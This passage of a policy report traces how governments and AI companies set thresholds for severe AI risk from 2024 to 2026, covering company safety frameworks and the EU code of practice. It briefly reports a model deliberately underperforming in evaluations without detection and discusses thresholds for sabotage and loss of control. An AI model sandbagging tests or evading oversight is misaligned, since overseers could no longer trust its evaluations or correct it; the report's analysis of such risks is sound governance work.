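No minister was on the programme. Brauner and Leung worked for public bodies that deal with frontier models, but they attended as specialists, with no mandate to negotiate.

The OECD and the institute later published a summary, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, which gives the arguments without saying who made them. Participants disagreed about whether AI could have numerical risk limits like those used in nuclear power and aviation. Some doubted it because frontier models are new, keep changing and have little history of accidents from which to calculate a rate. The models are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to estimate all the harm they might do. Others replied that nuclear power was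 still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair answer to the shortage of data but a weaker one to the point about general-purpose systems, since a reactor has one main job and engineers can list most of the ways it could fail.

Participants agreed that a threshold is useful when somebody can measure a model against it. Capability thresholds meet this condition best, because companies already test for capabilities and governments can run their own tests. Participants also valued studies with human subjects for tracking known risks and finding new ones. Several said it was difficult to work out which level of capability corresponds to a given level of risk. Organisations do this in different ways and are unsure of the results.

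Participants agreed more about which dangers to cover. They observed that company frameworks tend to set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for models acting autonomously. Some warned against holding all of these to one standard of evidence, since cybercrime is an established problem and autonomous AI is a new one. Others worried about groupthink and wanted developers to keep checking their list against a broader range of possible harms.

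The participants acknowledged, as some at the OECD's November meeting had, that thresholds depend on value judgements, and added that a precise probability can hide this. They wanted the public to help set thresholds, along with governments, companies and specialists. The organisers said the discussions in Paris "started this urgent process".

The summary ends with open questions about how an assessor should measure each type of threshold, how the rules can discourage companies from gaming the tests, how specialists in AI and in other fields can reach a consensus, and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The organisers proposed no threshold, but they invited researchers to write to a dedicated mailbox at Britain's technology department. Like the OECD's consultation, the summary carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily official.

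### The political turn

President Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) reports that he revoked the 2023 executive order on AI the same day. This also ended the American compute threshold, which was part of that order. Three days later he signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

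The new order does not mention Seoul, and the ministers' plan was not a measure under the old order, so Trump did not formally withdraw from the plan. An American official who wanted to propose thresholds would still have had to reconcile them with the new policy. The change also came very late. If the signatories had been on course to meet their deadline, they should have had a draft by January.

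Vance told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He did not reject international rules altogether, but wanted rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* leads with his best-known line, that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". His examples of bad regulation, also reported in Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), were European laws on online content and privacy, which have little to do with biological weapons or models that escape human control. The speech shows how unwelcome new international limits would have been in Washington, but it is weaker evidence of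 the administration's view of severe-risk thresholds in particular.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after the summit. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". The institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the government could not ignore the possibility of risks from the models themselves.

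The institute's remit still included both dangers that the ministers had named, weapons and loss of control. So although some people took the new name as a retreat from safety, there is little evidence of a retreat on the subject of the Seoul pledge. But neither Kyle's letter nor the press release gives the institute the task of setting thresholds.

### What governments said afterwards

British ministers have answered several questions in Parliament that touched on Seoul, without saying what became of the governments' plan to define thresholds. In January 2025, the government said it intended to place binding requirements on the companies developing the most powerful models, building on the "voluntary commitments" made at Bletchley and Seoul (UK Parliament, 2025). In the Lords debate of 29 April, Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain, having signed in Seoul but not in Paris, was going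 backwards. Vallance replied that it was "most certainly not" and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute. An exchange in July concerned only the companies' own Seoul commitments. An MP asked how the government would make sure that companies honoured them, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected them to do so and that the institute was discussing the matter with all major developers (Parallel Parliament).

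The closest thing to an official account came in January 2026, when the technology minister Kanishka Narayan was asked whether the government had defined a threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger action. He replied that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage the risks from weapons of mass destruction, including "defining thresholds for harm". His own department did not set thresholds in areas that belonged to others. In his reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he did not mention Seoul or say whether those departments had set any thresholds for AI models. This is an odd position for the technology department, since technology ministers had met in Seoul and singled out chemical and biological weapons.

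France, which hosted the summit where the deadline fell, does not appear to have publicly explained what happened to the plan. It is less clear whether the Korean government or the EU institutions ever did.

### The three tests

**Proposals on time.** The governments almost certainly failed this test, the easiest of the three. The declaration contains no proposals, the governance working group was making a map, and the OECD session ended with questions. Think tanks and university researchers had written proposals, but no signatory government is known to have put one before the others. The ministers never promised to publish anything, so a confidential draft would have been enough. Such a draft is hard to rule out but unlikely, because the British institute co-organised a public session on thresholds three days before the summit, and the programme describes the Seoul plan as an ambition, with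 no hint of a draft.

The signatories can claim a little credit for the collaboration they had planned, since officials from the British institute and the EU AI Office met with companies, civil society and academics on 7 February. But no other government bodies took part, and the discussion was about thresholds in general.

Governments did not adopt a shared list of capabilities that could pose severe risks, and the Paris signatories did not repeat the two that ministers had named in Seoul. The closest equivalent was the overlap between company frameworks that participants noticed in Palaiseau. Several companies published frameworks for the summit, which fulfilled the companies' pledge but not the ministers'.

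Governments had not agreed on any thresholds, so outsiders had nothing to check. The people in Palaiseau knew that measurement mattered but were still asking which methods to use.

The governments had not met their pledge by the Paris summit. The British minister Saqib Bhatti had led MPs to expect considerably more than the pledge, and that did not happen at Paris either.

### Failure or change of subject

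Critics took the missing thresholds as a sign of a larger problem. The newsletter Transformer argued in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that Paris should have built on the Seoul promises about risk thresholds and capability tests, but "ignored them entirely". This is slightly too strong, given the side event and the declaration's line noting earlier commitments, but it fairly describes the main summit. Stuart Russell, one of the co-chairs behind the OECD consultation, saw a leaked draft of the declaration and called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

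Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than given it a lower priority. Presentations on company safety frameworks and new security threats took place in hotels around Paris, and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned after Bletchley, was discussed in a back room.

Defenders of the summit approved of the change of subject. The eTrade for all commentary calls it "a leap forward", away from speculative long-term risks and towards jobs, innovation, market concentration and the public good. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, three Oxford scholars, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, also welcome the move away from talk of existential threats, but are disappointed that the leading democracies failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

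There is a good case for a summit on work, energy and access to AI, especially one attended by more than 100 countries, most of which do not build frontier models. But covering those topics did not require dropping the thresholds. Helping someone make a chemical weapon is hardly a remote or philosophical danger, and the Seoul ministers had included it in a statement that was mostly about innovation and inclusion. The summit's defenders think other things mattered more, but they do not argue that the pledge was kept.

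After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to steer the next summit, in India, back to the aims of Bletchley, because a meeting that tried to cover extreme risks, inclusion and economic growth together would produce watered-down results on all three. He argued that work on the most dangerous capabilities should go on in smaller, dedicated processes, in which the British and American institutes test models before release and help companies strengthen their safety frameworks.

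## The thresholds companies set for themselves, 2024 to 2026

Companies have done more than governments to define thresholds for severe AI risk. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which state a company's thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. The frameworks vary widely in strictness, and the leading developers now make some promises conditional on what their competitors do.

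### The companies' pledge

The second of the companies' eight promises, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company would also check whether a model had crossed a threshold and monitor how close it was to doing so. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

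Under the fourth promise, a company may then develop or deploy the model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government featured this promise prominently in its announcement.

The ministers' plan the next day was weaker in almost every respect. It called for safeguards against "severe" risks, whereas the companies' pledge required work to stop if a risk was "intolerable". The companies had promised to finish their frameworks by the Paris summit, while the ministers only hoped to have proposals by then. The companies also used the firm verb "undertake", though it has no legal force in a voluntary pledge.

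Governments had a small part in the companies' plan. The companies agreed to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. For Zhipu AI, that meant China, which had not signed the ministers' statement. In the eighth promise, the companies said they would explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. With these qualifiers, a company could keep its word without consulting any government.

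The companies accepted that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. This gave governments more influence, because companies would have been expected to match any thresholds the ministers agreed on. The ministers did not agree on any, so the companies have had little to align with.

### Which companies published

Three companies had frameworks before they signed the Seoul pledge. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024, four days before the pledge. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, which was the deadline. At least four signatories therefore published in time. Other frameworks appeared around the time of the summit, so the exact number of signatories that met the deadline is uncertain.

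More companies joined the pledge later, and the UK government added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, gives a total of 20 signatories and lists 12 published frameworks as of December 2025. Ten are from the original 16 companies and two are from Magic and Nvidia. By METR's count, the other six original companies, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, still had no framework ten months after the deadline.

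A company can also publish a framework without setting the thresholds it promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, all but those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Nine companies had stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Only six had all three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. They include several of the most advanced developers, but fewer than a third of the signatories had covered the core of the pledge.

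### From threat to decision

Setting a threshold is one step in a longer procedure for a company. The procedure begins with a threat scenario, which describes how a model could contribute to a disaster. In one common scenario, a person with some scientific training uses a model to obtain, grow and release a pathogen.

Companies select the scenarios they consider most serious. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible path to harm and a way to measure the relevant capability. The potential harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be impossible to cause in the same way with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

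The company then works out what a model would need to be able to do for the scenario to happen. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each threshold as the minimum set of abilities that could lead to severe harm, and calls it a "critical capability level".

Next, testers measure what the model can do. METR describes three of the tests that Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. One was an uplift trial, which measures how much access to a model helps novices. Another tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and the third was a set of biology questions. Testers try to get the best performance they can, because a model that does poorly with a weak prompt may do much better for a determined user. Google DeepMind also sets a lower "alert threshold". A model that reaches it may reach the critical level before the next full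 assessment.

This step assumes that the model is not hiding its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, though the company had seen this mainly in tests where researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, the finding weakens a low score as evidence that a model is below a threshold.

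If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from thieves, who could run the model without restrictions. Deployment measures, such as filters, account bans and monitoring, make it harder for ordinary users to misuse the model.

Finally, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee supervises. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decides after reading a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Neither company needs outside approval.

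### Biological weapons in three frameworks

The three leading Western developers all set thresholds for help with biological weapons. The ministers had described this danger as a model's ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors. The table paraphrases the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026; the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework; and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company was still applying in September 2026.

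| Threshold | Who receives help | What the model makes possible | Point of comparison | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining, and using, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | Keep or improve existing filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | Creating a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, without a world-class specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses |
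| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | Strong safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or automating the entire production of a regulated or new one | Not stated | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
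| Google DeepMind, tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks causing significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | Proportionate safeguards and a review of remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind, critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI | As above, with a safety case and a higher recommended level of security |

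These definitions are more useful than the ministers' phrase because they generally specify who is getting help, and several give a point of comparison. But no company has put a figure on how much help is too much. OpenAI refers to "meaningful" assistance and Anthropic to models that "significantly help", whereas the Berkeley researchers had proposed an increase of 25 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success.

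Because the companies word their thresholds differently, the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Suppose a model guides a biology graduate through making a known toxin that could kill about 50 people, and the graduate could not have managed it with the tools of 2021. Read literally, OpenAI's High threshold covers this case, because it applies to known threats and has no minimum death toll. Anthropic's probably does not, since 50 deaths would fall short of catastrophic damage. At Google DeepMind the model might reach the tracked level but not the critical one, though it is hard to be sure because the company does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research centre GovAI, also points out this weakness.

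If a team of recent PhD graduates with several million dollars used a model to design a new pathogen as dangerous as COVID-19, the model would exceed Anthropic's upper threshold and very likely OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google DeepMind's thresholds cover only actors with low to medium resources, which may or may not include a team with that much money.

Two companies may respond differently even when they agree that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic could continue under protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied more widely. A government basing a common threshold on company practice would have to choose between both the companies' definitions and the responses they require.

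### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from the non-profit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. The researchers adapted them from a risk management scheme based partly on practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance.

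Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so most could improve considerably by copying their competitors.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. A full definition needs both a severity and a likelihood. OpenAI, for instance, quantifies severe harm but gives no probability, promising only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Such wording falls short of the checkable thresholds the companies had promised in Seoul. Outsiders can sometimes check a company's test results, but without knowing how much risk it tolerates, they cannot tell whether it set the threshold in the right place.

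The researchers also found that most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and that their plans for a model escaping human control consisted largely of open research questions. Phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide whether to take major steps, including pausing development.

The scores should be treated with some caution. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was also the lead author of the scheme behind the criteria, and other specialists might weight the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written down, which may not match what they do. They also acknowledge that low marks may be natural in such a young field. That is a better excuse for low marks in risk analysis than in governance. In risk analysis, even the best practices of all 12 companies combined would have earned only 39%, which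 suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. In governance, where steps such as appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors require no scientific breakthrough, the same combination would have earned 75%, against a median of 20%.

### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and reduced its capability levels to two, High and Critical. It said each level now corresponds to specific commitments. It also dropped its threshold for persuasion, saying it would address that risk through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Persuasion may also have been a poor fit for the new criteria, because its harms tend to build up slowly.

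Another change affected the second danger that ministers had named in Seoul, the evasion of human oversight. OpenAI had tracked "model autonomy" as a single category. It now split this up and kept a threshold only for AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research. It moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics because, it said, its account of the threat was not mature enough. Deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards are on the same list. OpenAI still studies these abilities and can require extra safeguards when it finds them, but they have no High or Critical thresholds.

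The revision also made it easier to release dangerous models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk, would now release a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards and would consider releasing a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released something similar. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the company does not say how much assurance its safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

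On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under its new framework, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

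OpenAI paused some of the work, including internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. A security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had contributed to these decisions. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, and two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with additional protections.

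The episode is good evidence that a company threshold can change what a company does, even when that means losing significant time and computing power. It also shows how much discretion the company keeps, since OpenAI wrote the threshold, measured the model, chose the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI has since said that it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out early guidelines for justifying the safety of a training run before continuing it.

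### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic made deeper changes. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that this promise had, since the first version, included a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

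The rewritten policy of 24 February 2026 ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. It has promised to keep to the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too, and it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

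Difficulty of measurement also contributed. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted in its log of changes, Anthropic (2026), that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. In its current policy, the company says it cannot give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its openness about this is welcome, but the lack of detail leaves it further from the checkable thresholds of the Seoul pledge.

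In March 2025, Anthropic added a second weapons threshold, covering substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. By 2026 this had become the threshold for novel weapons, and it concerned a well-funded team that would otherwise need a leading specialist. Anthropic revised the wording again in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The result is hard to call tighter or looser, because the threshold now covers a weaker actor but requires the model to contribute more. The weapons thresholds also no longer mention radiological or nuclear weapons.

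Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic introduced a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where a model with wide access could carry out sabotage. It also began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of those reports and to approve the reviewers.

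### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. When it published version 3.0 in September 2025, it said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the most rigorous treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). That version included a threshold for harmful manipulation, an area close to the one OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced the lower, "tracked" levels for weapons and for models that might undermine human control. It also raised the recommended security for models that reach a critical level for misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

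The GovAI commentary approves of both changes but calls the threshold for loss of control "notably vague". It also criticizes Google DeepMind for not explaining who can block a release or when outside experts will take part.

Google DeepMind may also consider what other public models can already do when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If a rival's model is as capable and less well protected, releasing another such model adds little risk. Raman and colleagues had warned against relying on this comparison alone. Stelling and colleagues add that companies measuring themselves against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

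All three companies now let their competitors' conduct affect what they do about a dangerous model, which weakens their promise to stop "in the extreme". The Seoul pledge made no such exception. The companies can cite the sentence that allowed them to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained why in public, but competition is not a scientific development.

### Whether governments handed the task over

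Companies have detailed thresholds, while governments have no agreed ones. Three companies had thresholds before the Seoul summit, and governments never had any for severe risk, so the job of setting them did not simply pass from governments to companies.

It is more plausible that governments delegated the setting of thresholds from the start. On the first day in Seoul, they secured a promise from companies to define the most consequential threshold, the point at which development or release must stop. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the companies' part as setting thresholds "beyond which they won't release their model", Computer Weekly reported. Governments reserved no power to approve these thresholds, and the companies could decide when a government's advice was appropriate.

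But the ministers' statement the next day is hard to reconcile with full delegation, because in it they planned thresholds of their own and set themselves a deadline. The requirement that company thresholds align with international agreements also suggests that governments expected to have a say later. They appear to have asked companies to set thresholds and kept a related task for themselves, but they did not complete it, which left thresholds to the companies whether or not anyone had intended that.

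Governments kept some influence through testing and advice. OpenAI says the views of the US government and its partners, among others, can shape its choice of risks, and it would consult American officials about a model that could help with nuclear weapons. It also promised to work with government agencies to test Astra. Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities, "where appropriate", if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with. A government tester who finds a dangerous ability can affect a company's decision, but governments have much more influence over how models are measured than over where companies set their thresholds. Under both frameworks, the company makes the final decision. Newer laws in the EU and California require the largest developers to have thresholds, but still let them choose the levels.

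On 7 February 2025, the day of the experts' session in Palaiseau, the Frontier Model Forum published the industry's explanation for the kind of thresholds companies use. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises the usual objections to compute thresholds and to numerical limits on risk, and concludes that capability thresholds are "an effective compromise" between the two.

This is a sound argument for using capability thresholds for now, but a weaker one for letting companies set them, which the Forum does not really argue for. The Forum writes that limits on acceptable risk involve difficult value judgements and should follow a "multilateral discussion". Setting a capability threshold involves the same judgements, though they are less visible. When a company decides how much a model may help a novice, it accepts, on everyone else's behalf, some chance of an attack. Stelling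 and colleagues observe that companies without an explicit risk tolerance still define one through the safeguards they choose, and that outsiders find this implicit tolerance hard to challenge.

By 2026 the companies were describing the limits of acting alone. Google DeepMind writes that some of its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. Anthropic goes further and suggests that third parties should probably govern all frontier developers, deciding which of them must prove that their systems are safe and whether the proof is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI has also proposed common limits.

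## The EU code of practice and national AI laws, 2025 to 2026

By December 2026 the EU, South Korea and California had laws in force that single out the most capable AI models, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All four contain numbers, but most of these refer to the computation used to train a model or the revenue of its developer, and none defines the level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The EU has come closest to the Seoul plan. Its code of practice names four risks that developers must assess, and its regulator can fine a company or have a model withdrawn, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

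### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) breaks the legal definition into three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

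The first part makes systemic risk a relative standard. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen has high-impact capabilities while it is among the best available, but it may lose that status once better models appear, even though it is no less dangerous. The Seoul ministers wanted to know when a risk becomes severe, and that should not depend on how capable other models are.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 kept this figure (European Commission, *Article 51*). A provider, the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the recital republished by the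 law firm Hannes Snellman. The provider can then contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

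The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter doubted that the 10²⁵ threshold would last. In a statement republished in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it and to explore thresholds based on capabilities. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

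### What providers have to do

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the models and their infrastructure secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The Act does not set a maximum level of risk for these models.

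The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Independent experts wrote it over nine months and several drafts, with comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat, have confirmed that companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

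In an appendix to the safety chapter, the drafters list four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including a model that significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
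- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The first two risks cover both dangers that ministers named in Seoul. The drafters added radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and did not limit the weapons risk to non-state actors. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which could range from major accidents to the concentration of power.

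For each risk, the company describes scenarios in which harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The drafters accept a number, a label such as "moderate" or "critical", or a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". The requirement is modest, but it includes probability, which company frameworks have often left out.

Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. A company can skip this step if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

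### Who chooses the threshold

The company does, under Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter. Samwald and colleagues use the term "systemic risk tiers" for what are in effect capability thresholds. For each of the four listed risks, the company has to define tiers that meet these conditions:

1. They are "appropriate", which the glossary explains as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk.
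2. They refer to what the model can do, though they may also take in its propensities, risk estimates or other measures.
3. They are measurable.
4. At least one of them is a tier the model has not yet reached.

The company then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that risks stay acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that miss some of a model's abilities or safeguards that users bypass. It also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

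These conditions restrict how a company writes its thresholds but leave it wide choice over how high to set them. For example, two companies might measure how much a model improves novices' success at a laboratory task related to biological weapons. One might set its tier at an improvement of 10 percentage points and the other at 40. A model that improves success by 25 points would pass the first company's tier but not the second's. Both tiers are measurable and concern capabilities. The second company would have to justify its higher figure, but Measure 4.1 contains no number that rules it out.

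Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, and if necessary restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model, before assessing the risks again.

This part of the code refers to risks "not determined to be acceptable" and does not define an unacceptable level of risk. In their Seoul pledge, the companies had promised to say when a risk would become intolerable. The code's wording is stricter in one way, because a company that does not know whether a risk is acceptable is not supposed to proceed. But it also means that nobody in government or industry has to write down the point at which a model should never be released.

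Measure 4.2 has no exception for what competitors do either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code, but all three now let other developers' conduct influence how they handle a dangerous model. This may not break the code, because a company could include its rivals' conduct in its criteria for acceptable risk. It would then have to persuade the AI Office that those criteria still keep the risk acceptable.

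The research centre CSET agrees that providers decide how much risk to accept, but considers it critical that they do so in advance, so that a company cannot raise its tolerance once it has a model ready to sell. The benefit is real but limited, because Measure 1.3 allows companies to update their frameworks. A company could still relax a tier before a release, but it would have to record how and why, and the AI Office would receive the new version within five business days of its approval.

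The code gives governments no fixed role in the choice. A signatory must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. It can answer that they have no influence, as companies could under their Seoul pledge.

### What the AI Office can do about a lax threshold

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, does not approve a company's tiers in advance, but signatories give it their unredacted frameworks. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory also gives the office a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable. The company must say what could make that justification fail and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

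If the office considers a tier too lax, it can object under the code that the tier is not appropriate, that it is not measurable, or that its safety margin is too small. It can also go beyond the code, because the drafters state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A company could therefore satisfy its own framework and still fail to meet its legal duty to mitigate systemic risk.

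The European Commission can evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level, Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to ask the provider for mitigation measures. The Commission may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider, which may offer commitments that the Commission can make binding.

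A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

These powers are considerable, but the Commission has to use them case by case. It must first show that a particular model is a serious concern, which is harder than showing that a model has passed a published limit. Companies cannot know beforehand which tiers the office would reject.

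### Who signed

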